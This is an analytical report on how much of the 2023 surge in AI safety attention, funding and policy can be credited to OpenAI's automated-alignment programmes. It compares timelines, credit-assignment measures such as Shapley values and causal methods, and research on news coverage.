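# How much of the 2023 surge in AI safety attention and resources was due to automated-alignment programmes

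## What rose in 2023, and what might have caused it

AI safety is the field that works to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. For most of its history it was a small field with a few organisations and a few large donors. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year AI safety had reached national newspapers, television news and heads of government. Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test advanced AI models. Partway through that year, in July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme to build AI systems that would do safety research.

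One argument for programmes like Superalignment is that they lead other people to treat AI safety as more urgent. The obvious evidence for this is the surge of 2023, which happened in the same year as the programme. But other events that year could also have contributed, including the release of much more capable models and public warnings from famous researchers. How much of the surge would have happened without plans to automate safety research?

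### Alignment and automated alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The term was already in some use outside the field before ChatGPT. In January 2022, Kahn (2022) explained it to Fortune's business readers in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. The problem arises because a modern language model learns its behaviour from huge quantities of text instead of being programmed line by line. Developers therefore correct that behaviour afterwards, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated highly.

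That method works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that writes a long program or a scientific paper may make mistakes that its human raters miss, and a model much cleverer than its raters could mislead them. One proposed solution is automated alignment, which means using AI systems to do some or all of the research needed to align more capable ones. People would first align a fairly modest system, then use it to work on methods for aligning its successors.

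### Urgency or reassurance

Automated-alignment plans may raise urgency because of what outsiders learn from them. A company that sells AI has commercial reasons to play down its dangers, so people may take notice when it puts its chief scientist and a fifth of its computing power on the problem. The plan also implies that very capable AI is close, because only a capable system could do the research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced OpenAI's programme, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI much smarter than people could lead to "human extinction" and could arrive within the decade.

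The opposing worry is that the same plan reassures people. If machines will soon do alignment research, ministers have less reason to regulate, donors to give now, and students to make a career of the subject. Leike and Sutskever gave some support to this reading too when they called the alignment of superintelligence "a tractable machine learning problem" and set themselves four years to solve its core.

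The announcement could have had both effects at once, on different people. The sentence about tractability comes in an appeal for job applicants, and capable researchers probably prefer problems they think they can solve. So a hopeful message might have drawn staff into the field while calming everybody else. This makes it hard to discuss the announcement's effect on "urgency" in general, and it is easier to ask how it affected specific things that we can count.

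Credit here means counterfactual impact, which is the outcome with a cause present minus the outcome had it been absent. Suppose newspapers ran 1,000 articles on AI danger in some month, 300 of them mentioned Superalignment, and editors would have run 950 articles had OpenAI never announced it. The programme's counterfactual impact is then 50 articles. The 300 mentions show only that journalists knew about the programme, and many of them would have written about AI danger that month anyway. Nobody can observe the figure of 950, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating it. When several causes were each enough to produce the result, the subtraction can also give every one of them a credit near zero.

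### Four things that could have risen

"The surge" lumps together at least four things: public attention, government action, money and staff.

Public attention shows up in counts of news articles, web searches and opinion polls. In June 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but a single poll cannot show whether that share had risen.

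Government action is the easiest of the four to trace to a cause. It consists of decisions, documents and institutions, most of which have exact dates, and officials often give reasons for them. However, the reasons ministers publish may differ from their actual ones.

Money for AI safety comes from philanthropists, public budgets and AI companies' own spending, and there is no reason to expect the three to move together. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT was released. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that the collapse also ended the FTX Future Fund, which had started funding AI safety only that year. Any total for philanthropic funding in 2023 therefore reflects the loss of that fund as well as any effect ChatGPT or Superalignment had on other donors.

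Staff means the number of people working on the problem, preferably measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. Hiring is slow because employers need a budget first, and a researcher who decided to change fields after reading OpenAI's July 2023 post might well not have started the new job until 2024.

A company could be at the centre of the new interest in AI and still cut jobs in a field close to alignment. GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the original ChatGPT, came out on 14 March 2023. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), published that day, noted that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had laid off one of its responsible-AI teams, according to news from the day before. Responsible-AI work is broader than alignment, so the layoffs are only weak evidence about alignment staffing.

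A cause may therefore explain much of one rise and none of another, so a single percentage for the whole surge would average over these differences.

### The order of events

The table lists the main events that people might count as causes of the surge, parts of it, or both. "Capability release" means the public launch of a more capable AI model.

| Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2022 | OpenAI publishes a plan to automate alignment research | Automated alignment |
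| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability release |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Capability release |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the pause letter | Public warning |
| 24 April 2023 | The British government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | Government action; money |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has left Google | Public warning |
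| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction-risk statement | Public warning |
| 7 June 2023 | The British government announces an AI safety summit | Government action |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces Superalignment | Automated alignment; money; staff |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by AI companies | Government action |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Government action |
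| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at the Bletchley summit; Britain and the United States launch AI safety institutes around the same time | Government action; money; staff |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers | Automated alignment; money |

Six of the thirteen events fall in the roughly seven months between the launch of ChatGPT and the announcement of Superalignment. Unless word of the programme leaked early, Superalignment had no part in the pause letter, the British funding, Hinton's warning, the extinction-risk statement or the decision to hold a summit. It could have affected the second half of the year, adding to attention that was already high. The programme itself produced the Fast Grants, so they count towards its effect, minus whatever OpenAI would have given to such research anyway.

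Some of the dates depend on which event is counted. Fortune (2023) reported Hinton's departure on 1 May, the day the New York Times published an interview with him, and the interview matters more for public attention than his last day at work. Ministers announced the summit on 7 June, named the place and month in a UK government release of 24 August, *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023), and held it in November. The British decision to hold the summit therefore came four weeks before Superalignment, although the summit itself came after.

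Several of the events also depended on earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came eight days after GPT-4 and asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than that model, so without GPT-4 the letter would have been different or would not have been written. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the prime minister's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It also cited experts who had warned "last week" that AI might endanger humanity, which is plainly a reference to the extinction-risk statement. The credit for the statement and the credit for the summit therefore overlap, although this does not prove that the statement caused the summit, since a government can cite a convenient warning for something it had already decided to do.

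The summit and the institutes need the most care, because they were results of the surge and also possible causes of what came next. A summit with a fixed date gives journalists something to write about and other governments a reason to have something ready. The American executive order came two days before the Bletchley meeting opened, which suggests such an effect but doesn't establish it. The institutes had budgets and employees, so a careless tally would count them three times, as government action, money and staff. If the summit did lead to further action, whatever caused the summit was also partly responsible for that action.

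Writers who looked back on 2023 gave automated alignment little attention. The summary of the year in the *Timeline of AI safety* names ChatGPT as the likely trigger for a race between companies, which raised the profile of AI and its critics. It then covers the pause letter, the task force, the executive order, the summit and the institutes, but not Superalignment. *High Anx-AI-ety*, a sceptical review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also omits Superalignment. It focuses on the pause letter, the fears of Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and what lawmakers did. Omission from a short summary is weak evidence, since a writer following the headlines could easily miss an influence on researchers or company budgets.

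### OpenAI's plan of 2022

A defender of the claim can reply that Superalignment was only the most visible programme of its kind, and that the idea of automating alignment had an effect earlier. The idea was certainly public earlier. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) appeared on 24 August, fourteen weeks before ChatGPT. Leike, who later co-led Superalignment, wrote it with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu.

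Leike and his co-authors set out three lines of work. The first was training on human feedback, which OpenAI was already using on its products. The second was training AI systems to help people judge other AI output. In one test, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read those comments found 50 percent more flaws on average. The third was training AI systems to do alignment research. They argued that judging research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could move towards reviewing the AI systems' work. They also argued that a system would need only human-level skill in the relevant subjects to be useful, and they expected such a system to be easier to align than one smarter than people in general.

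The three acknowledged that the least capable model that can help with alignment might already be dangerous if it isn't properly aligned, in which case researchers would have to solve alignment before the model could help them solve it. They added that their existing models were not yet good enough to help.

The plan seems to have drawn attention mostly from specialists. The AI news site The Decoder covered it in some detail in *The alignment problem or how AI could become human-friendly*, with a section on machines that research alignment on their own. The liveliest response came from inside the field in the week of ChatGPT's launch, when Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* passed on the views of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Both disagreed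 with OpenAI's approach but were glad that the company had published a plan, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. So the 2022 plan did create some pressure on other laboratories, roughly as the claim predicts, but among people who already thought the matter urgent.

Governments show no sign of having taken up automated alignment. Neither the UK government's press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, nor the June release on the summit mentions it. The April release names ChatGPT and Google's Bard and discusses economic growth at length.

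Superalignment had a wider audience from the start than the first plan. SiliconANGLE published *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023) on the day of the announcement, and the South China Morning Post, a general newspaper, also covered it. The basic idea had changed little in the ten months or so since the first plan, so the wider audience suggests that the surge made automated alignment considerably better known, whether or not automated alignment also contributed to the surge. But the 2023 announcement also included a deadline, a large promise of computing power and a mention of human extinction, whereas the earlier post had referred only to "substantial risks to humanity". Those additions might have made news even without the surge.

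The GPT-4 launch is also hard to assign to a single cause, because it was both a capability release and a step in an automated-alignment programme. In the launch post, OpenAI said that it was using the model to help people evaluate AI output, and described this as the start of the second phase of its alignment strategy. That phase matches the second line of work in the 2022 plan. Few newspaper readers could have known this. Guzman's launch-day report covered the bar exam scores, the invented facts and the $20 subscription, but not the alignment strategy.

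## Methods for dividing credit among overlapping causes

Dividing credit among causes this entangled requires a measure that can handle overlap and a way to estimate its inputs. Philosophers and game theorists have worked mainly on the measure, while economists and epidemiologists have worked mainly on the estimates, usually for events whose causes were much easier to separate than those of the 2023 surge.

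### Two measures of credit

Counterfactual impact rests on an old idea about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who described a cause as "something that makes a difference". Let N be the full set of causes, and let v(S) be the size of the outcome when only the causes in the set S are present. Then:

Counterfactual impact of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

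The difficult part is deciding what "without i" means. For OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, the right comparison keeps GPT-4, the pause letter and everything else up to 4 July 2023 as they were, and removes only the announcement. If we inferred from the missing announcement that OpenAI's models must have been less impressive, and that newspapers would then have cared less about AI, we would be crediting the announcement with the effects of the models. Lewis called this a backtracking counterfactual and excluded it for that reason. For OpenAI's first plan, the imagined history has to split from the real one in August 2022, before ChatGPT, so it relies much more on guesswork.

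The Shapley value comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for games in which players cooperate. As Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained it, the value is what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random. For our purposes the players are causes. Imagine them arriving one at a time, each getting credit for whatever it adds on arrival, and then average those additions over every possible order:

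Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P with i) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of causes, P is the set of causes that arrived before i, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

An invented example shows how the two measures differ. C stands for capability releases, W for expert warnings and A for the automated-alignment programme. The outcome is the number of extra articles about AI danger in one month.

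| Causes present | Extra articles |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| C | 50 |
| W | 5 |
| A | 2 |
| C and W | 90 |
| C and A | 58 |
| W and A | 8 |
| C, W and A | 100 |

Without C, only 8 of the 100 articles remain, so the counterfactual impact of C is 92. The same subtraction gives 42 for W and 10 for A. These add up to 144, more than the 100 articles, because articles that needed more than one cause are counted more than once. C alone produces 50 and W alone produces 5, but together they produce 90, so 35 articles appear only when both are present. Removing either one removes all 35, so each gets full credit for them.

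For the Shapley values we need all six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | C adds | W adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, W, A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| C, A, W | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| W, C, A | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| W, A, C | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| A, C, W | 56 | 42 | 2 |
| A, W, C | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 70.8 | 23.3 | 5.8 |

Before rounding, the averages sum to exactly 100. C and W now share the 35 joint articles equally.

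The argument for this average is that no other rule has all four of the properties that Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) set out as axioms in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. The shares sum to the whole. A cause that never adds anything gets nothing. Two causes that always add the same amount get the same share. If the outcome is a sum, such as the number of articles in two newspapers, each cause's shares for the separate newspapers add up to its share for both together.

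Both measures depend on outcomes that nobody has observed. In the example, a historian could observe only the 100, and perhaps the zero from the period before any of the causes. The other six values are for combinations of causes that never occurred. Counterfactual impact requires one of those six for each cause, while the Shapley value requires all of them. With ten causes, the Shapley value would require values for 1,024 combinations.

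### When one cause produces another

The example so far assumes that each cause could have occurred without the others, but the causes in 2023 were not independent. OpenAI's plans to automate alignment research, like the pause letter, depended on earlier models, since the idea would hardly have seemed plausible without good models.

Suppose C causes both W and A. Removing C then also removes the warnings and the programme, so C's counterfactual impact rises from 92 to 100. W and A stay at 42 and 10, as long as neither causes the other. It can therefore be true both that the new models caused all the extra articles and that the programme caused ten of them. Showing that capability releases caused the whole surge would not rule out an effect from automated alignment.

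The 100 is a total effect, meaning the whole difference a cause makes by any route. A direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through the other causes under study. Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, finds it by holding those other causes fixed and changing only the one of interest. The result can depend on the levels at which they are fixed. C adds 92 articles when the warnings and the programme are both present, but 50 when both are absent. Pearl's "natural" direct effect holds the other causes at the levels they would have had without C. Here both would have been absent, so the natural direct effect is 50.

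The natural indirect effect is calculated by leaving C out but letting the warnings and the programme happen as they would have with C, which gives 8 articles. The two effects total 58 articles. The remaining 42 require the models together with at least one of the other causes, so they can't be credited to either route alone.

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that might cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which carry their own risk of clots. Superalignment may similarly have both alarmed and reassured people, so evidence of alarm alone would not show that the programme raised urgency overall.

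Causal order is a problem for the Shapley value too. Four of the six orders in the table put a warning or the programme ahead of the models, which makes little sense if the models caused both. Frye and colleagues therefore drop the requirement of equal treatment, so they can count only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. That leaves two orders here, and the shares become 50 for C, 41 for W and 9 for A. C's share falls because C now always comes before any warnings it could combine with.

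One could instead count everything C sets off as part of C's value. Adding C would then contribute all 100, leaving nothing for the others to add. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) provides a way to split such a contribution into direct and indirect parts, which here would be 50 each.

| Measure | C | W | A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact, independent causes | 92 | 42 | 10 | 144 |
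| Shapley value | 70.8 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 100 |
| Counterfactual impact, C causes W and A | 100 | 42 | 10 | 152 |
| Shapley value, only orders with C first | 50 | 41 | 9 | 100 |
| Shapley value, C credited with all it sets off | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The programme's share therefore ranges from 0 to 10 percent on the same invented facts, depending on the measure. A percentage for automated alignment means little unless the person giving it says which measure they used.

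### Overdetermination

In the example, the causes help one another, so their counterfactual impacts add up to more than the whole. When causes can replace one another, the impacts add up to less. The extreme case is overdetermination, in which several causes were each enough to produce the outcome. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* illustrates this with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz both invented it at about the same time, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

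A weaker form of this is probably more common. In one of Shapley's examples, one trader has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and a matching pair is worth a dollar. Under the Shapley value, the left glove's owner gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Their counterfactual impacts would be a dollar for the left glove's owner and nothing for either of the others. Something similar could happen if a news story about AI danger needed both an impressive new model and a famous person to warn about it, and two famous people were ready to speak.

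When success is uncertain, overlapping causes can each receive more than zero counterfactual credit. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* considers three teams working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 percent chance of being the only one to succeed, and these chances sum to 37.5 percent. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent, so adding up each team's expected counterfactual impact would leave out more than half the value of having all three.

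Pre-emption looks similar but calls for a different judgement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The dictator would have died either way, but only the first assassin killed him. A newspaper might likewise have run a long feature on AI danger in March 2023 because of the pause letter, when it would otherwise have run a similar one in May because of Hinton. The letter caused the feature, but its main effect was to bring it forward by some weeks. Any estimate for 2023 therefore needs to specify the period it covers, because an event can have a large impact on July's coverage and almost none on the year's total.

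### Whether to use Shapley values

Sempere argues that counterfactual impact misleads people who act together. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs all $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or they can each fund a separate project that produces 10. Each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units of the joint project, so if both maximise their counterfactual impact they choose it, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so if both maximise their Shapley value they choose the separate projects.

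Critics reply that the fault lies in badly modelled counterfactuals. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes this argument with cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Alice's choice depends on what Bob will do. If he will give to the joint project whatever she does, joining him produces 15 units in total and going elsewhere produces 10, so she should join. If he would follow her into a separate project, the joint project produces 15 and the separate one 20, so she should choose the separate one. A careful counterfactual gives the right answer in both cases. According to the post, impacts can also sum to more than the benefit, and there is no reason why they should match it.

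The discussion under Manheim's post includes a case in which Shapley values lead to waste. Three groups can each pay 2 for a 50 percent chance of solving a problem worth 8, and one success is enough. The expected net benefit is 2 with one or two groups but falls to 1 with all three. Each group's Shapley value is then one third, so if groups act whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three will take part. Vasco Grilo answered that groups should compare this return with their other options instead of with doing nothing. Manheim had called Shapley values the indisputably correct approach to cooperation, but he agreed that they are sometimes the wrong tool. He still thought that large funders often need something like them, because other funders respond to large funders' decisions.

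A commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that dividing credit for a past event is a different task from deciding what to do, and separating the two resolves much of the disagreement. In the invented example, a donor who expects the models and the warnings to come anyway would gain ten articles by funding the programme. If the programme cost as much as eight articles were worth, its Shapley share of 5.8 would wrongly suggest turning it down. A well-modelled counterfactual is therefore the better guide to what to fund next, while the Shapley value has the advantage, when dividing a past rise among its causes, that the shares sum to the rise.

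Its shares also depend on how finely one divides the causes, a weakness that matters a good deal for 2023. In Sempere's example, a charity sends reminders that increase the number of people a government vaccinates. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one agent, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. "Expert warnings" could likewise be one cause or several. If we split W into two warnings that have no effect without each other, their combined share rises from 23.3 to 29.5 and the models' share falls from 70.8 to 64.9, with no change in the facts. The programme's share falls only from 5.8 to 5.6.

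### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is the simplest way to estimate one of the missing numbers. The researcher fits a trend to the data before an event, extends it past the event, and treats the extension as what would have happened otherwise. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini apply this method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital data, they found that admissions for acute heart problems fell by about 11 percent after the ban.

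The standard equation, in the form that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in a corrigendum, gave to replace their original version, is:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Y is the outcome at time t, T is the time since the start of the data, and T₀ is the date of the event. X is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope after it. The original equation had T in place of (T − T₀), so β₂ would have been the gap between the two trend lines at the start of the data instead of at the event.

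The method suits an event with a clear date, no other possible causes close by, and an outcome that responds quickly. March 2023 fails the second condition. The pause letter came out eight days after GPT-4, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for a complete halt to advanced AI training, appeared a week after that. Because all three fall in the same month, no regression on monthly data can separate their effects.

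More frequent data is of limited help. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives a version of the equation with a separate jump and slope for each event, but estimating a slope requires at least two observations. Weekly data has only one observation between GPT-4 and the letter, and one between the letter and the article. Daily data has enough observations, but daily news counts are noisy and rise and fall with the working week. Reporters might also take a week to write about a new model, which would make GPT-4's effect look like the letter's.

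This problem is common in public reactions to alarming events. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* describes how a widely reported incident often leads to several reforms at about the same time, so researchers can't isolate the effect of one. Such neighbouring events are confounders. A longer data series from before the event gives a better estimate of the earlier trend, but it doesn't separate the effects of events that happened together.

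Superalignment is an easier case because the next event in the table of causes, the White House commitments, came 16 days later. That is long enough to look for a short jump in daily coverage or searches, but hardly long enough to look for a lasting change in slope. However, OpenAI announced Superalignment the day after the US Independence Day holiday, when news output would have risen anyway.

One useful check is to repeat the analysis with a false date for the event. *The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme* shifted the scheme's start by 8, 16, 24 and 48 weeks in each direction, on the expectation that a real effect would fade as the false date moved further from the true one. If the number of articles on AI danger rose no more on 5 July 2023 than on an ordinary Wednesday in June, there would be little sign of an immediate effect on the press.

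Researchers can also look for a reversal when a policy ends. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, but the end of a well-known safety team is itself alarming news, so attention could have risen both when the programme began and when it ended.

### Comparison groups

If the trouble is that too much happened at once, a natural response is to find a place where everything happened except the event of interest. Difference-in-differences does this by comparing the change in a group that the event affected with the change in a group that it did not:

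Effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) uses the example of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which some American states expanded and others did not. Subtracting the change in insurance coverage in the states that did not expand Medicaid from the change in those that did removes any change common to both groups. This works only if coverage in the two groups would have changed by the same amount, on average, had no state expanded Medicaid, which is called the parallel-trends assumption.

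Synthetic control is a related method that uses a weighted mixture of cases when no single case is a good comparison. To study the Bletchley summit, for instance, a researcher might find that a mixture of 50 percent Canadian, 30 percent Australian and 20 percent Irish press coverage (illustrative weights) closely matched British coverage up to June 2023, and then check whether British coverage diverged from it. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) applies a hybrid of the two methods to data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

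Both methods need a comparison group that the event didn't affect, and a worldwide release leaves few such groups. Researchers studying ChatGPT have looked for them in countries without official access. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with its Russian-language version, a similar Chinese site and two mathematics forums. It reports that activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly relative to the others. It describes the comparison sites only as "less affected", so they may not fully meet the methods' requirement.

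The comparison is weaker the more people got round the restrictions. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) finds that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibited it. This held even among Asian countries where English is not an official language and where demand should have been similar. If ChatGPT also changed the supposedly untouched group, subtracting that group's change will hide part of the effect.

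Italy offers a better experiment because it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 while its neighbours did not. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. This is a good way to study how ChatGPT affected programming, but it would be a poor way to study fear of AI, since Italians could still read about ChatGPT and the ban gave their newspapers another reason to write about its dangers.

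Superalignment's effect is even harder to estimate because OpenAI's public announcement reached every country on the same day, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. One could instead compare coverage of AI danger with coverage of another topic, such as the risks of biotechnology. But newspapers have limited space and reporters, so AI stories might push out biotechnology stories. Biotechnology coverage would then fall because of the announcement, and the estimated effect would be too high. These methods are more promising for national causes such as the Bletchley summit.

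### Process tracing

Some outcomes are single decisions, which have no trend to extrapolate. Historians and political scientists study these with process tracing, which means following a decision through documents and testimony to find evidence of which causes influenced it. The reasoning is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence.

Take another invented example. Before opening the files, a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an automated-alignment programme influenced some government decision. If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the officials' records name it. If it did not, there is still a 5 percent chance, because officials sometimes mention things that made no difference. The researcher then reads the records and finds no mention of the programme:

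P(influence, given no mention) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.84 ≈ 9.5%

The missing mention cuts the probability by about half. A mention in the records would have raised the probability to 75 percent, so a mention is much stronger evidence than its absence. This follows from the 5 percent figure, which assumes that officials rarely name a programme for show. The figure should be far higher for a press release that lists every recent AI event, so a mention there would be weaker evidence.

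The result also depends on how complete the records are. If officials would have named a real influence only 20 percent of the time, perhaps because the only surviving document is a short press notice, the lack of a mention lowers the probability only from 20 to about 17 percent. Two independent sets of records as complete as those in the first example, neither mentioning the influence, would lower it to about 4 percent. Two press releases from one department are not independent, though, since the same people may have written both with the same omissions.

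A 9.5 percent chance that the programme had some influence does not mean that it deserves 9.5 percent of the credit, because that influence might have been trivial, such as a sentence in a briefing, or decisive. Process tracing is better at showing whether a cause played a part than how large that part was. Even so, for the British and American governments' decisions in 2023, dated records are likely to be more informative than any regression.

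### The rule of timing

Under all these methods, a cause gets no credit for events that came before it. This rule can be applied without statistics, and it excludes Superalignment as a cause of the events of spring 2023.

A later event can seem to affect earlier outcomes when people anticipate it. In *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out that the assumption economists call "no anticipation" is trivial if read literally, since future events never affect past outcomes. Economists actually want to rule out people changing their behaviour because they know a policy is coming. In such cases the cause is the knowledge, which comes before the change in behaviour. The Bletchley summit is a clear example, because other governments knew about it almost five months ahead.

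A rise before an event can therefore have more than one explanation. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) deals with cases where the affected group was already diverging from the comparison group before the event. People may have been anticipating the event, the two groups may have been on different trends all along, or both, and the pre-event data alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Crediting Superalignment with part of the earlier rise would require separate evidence of a leak or a private briefing. OpenAI's published plan of August 2022 would not be enough, because the credit for an official's acting on it in April 2023 would belong to the plan, not to an announcement that was still ten weeks away.

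## News coverage and public searches after ChatGPT

News coverage of AI had multiplied and turned towards the dangers by the end of May 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced Superalignment in July, so the announcement could not have caused that change. It is harder to say how much of the change came from ChatGPT and how much from that spring's warnings, or whether the announcement added to it afterwards.

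### The growth in coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the fullest comparison. It covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's launch. Together, the sites published an average of 132 such articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it, a little over a sixfold rise. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise, but the monthly averages add up to 5,844 articles over the year, almost exactly the number collected, so the sixfold figure fits the data.

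The rise varied a lot between sites. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while the five Indian sites grew about tenfold from very little. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from before the launch. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, though they doubted that this seriously distorted the results. They also left out sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times, which ministers and donors may well read more than BuzzFeed.

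Other measures of attention rose at about the same time. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) finds that the number of people posting about AI each week was steady until around December 2022 and then rose quickly, as did Google searches for AI. None of the spring warnings had appeared yet, so ChatGPT is by far the most likely cause of this first rise.

### The turn towards danger

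To study how journalists wrote about AI, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kinds of situation a sentence describes, known as frames. A sentence about artists who warn against AI images, for example, contains the frame "Warning". They picked 19 frames connected with danger, including "Weapon" and "Catastrophe". Two annotators each read 400 sentences containing such frames, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. The table gives both annotators' results as a range. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can.

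| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with danger language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| "Warning" frames as a share of all frames | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about extinction or similar risks | 10.5–11.5% | 16.5–17.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified risks | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
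| Articles that mention AGI | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

Roughly four fifths of the increase in articles with danger language came from the growth in AI coverage overall. The percentages imply about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the later figure would still have been about 317.

The remaining fifth is also a little uncertain, because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the launch, up from 8.8, and a longer discussion is more likely to include a danger word. But longer discussions alone would not raise danger frames as a share of all frames, and that share rose by about a quarter.

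The hand-coded sentences show a larger change. Annotators could tell an article about AI that detects fraud from one about AI that commits it, which isn't possible from the frames alone. The share of danger sentences in which AI was the threat rose from about a third to about two thirds. The share in which AI helped against a danger fell from 28 or 29 percent to between 14.5 and 17.5 percent.

Only a small part of this was about extinction. The annotators put 21 to 23 of the 200 sentences from before the launch in that category, and 33 to 35 of the 200 from after it, a difference that could be chance in samples of this size. The doubling of sentences about broad or unspecified dangers is much less likely to be chance. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to these vaguer worries and to worries about particular uses of AI, such as fraud and cheating. The share of articles mentioning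 AGI stayed the same, but there were many more articles, so the number mentioning it rose from 15 before the launch to 100 after.

Extinction was also a minor theme in a wider sample. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to list the harms described in news articles from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks came first, legal risks second and existential risks fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. Automated alignment mainly addresses the risk that very capable systems will escape human control, so most of the rise in "danger" coverage concerned problems that Superalignment was not meant to solve.

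### ChatGPT or the spring warnings

The six months after ChatGPT's launch also include the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's interview and the first two days of the extinction-risk statement. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of all these events to ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causation. The tripling of "Warning" frames is probably the figure most affected, since reporters were bound to write "warn" more often after more than a thousand people signed the pause letter and Hinton left Google to warn about AI.

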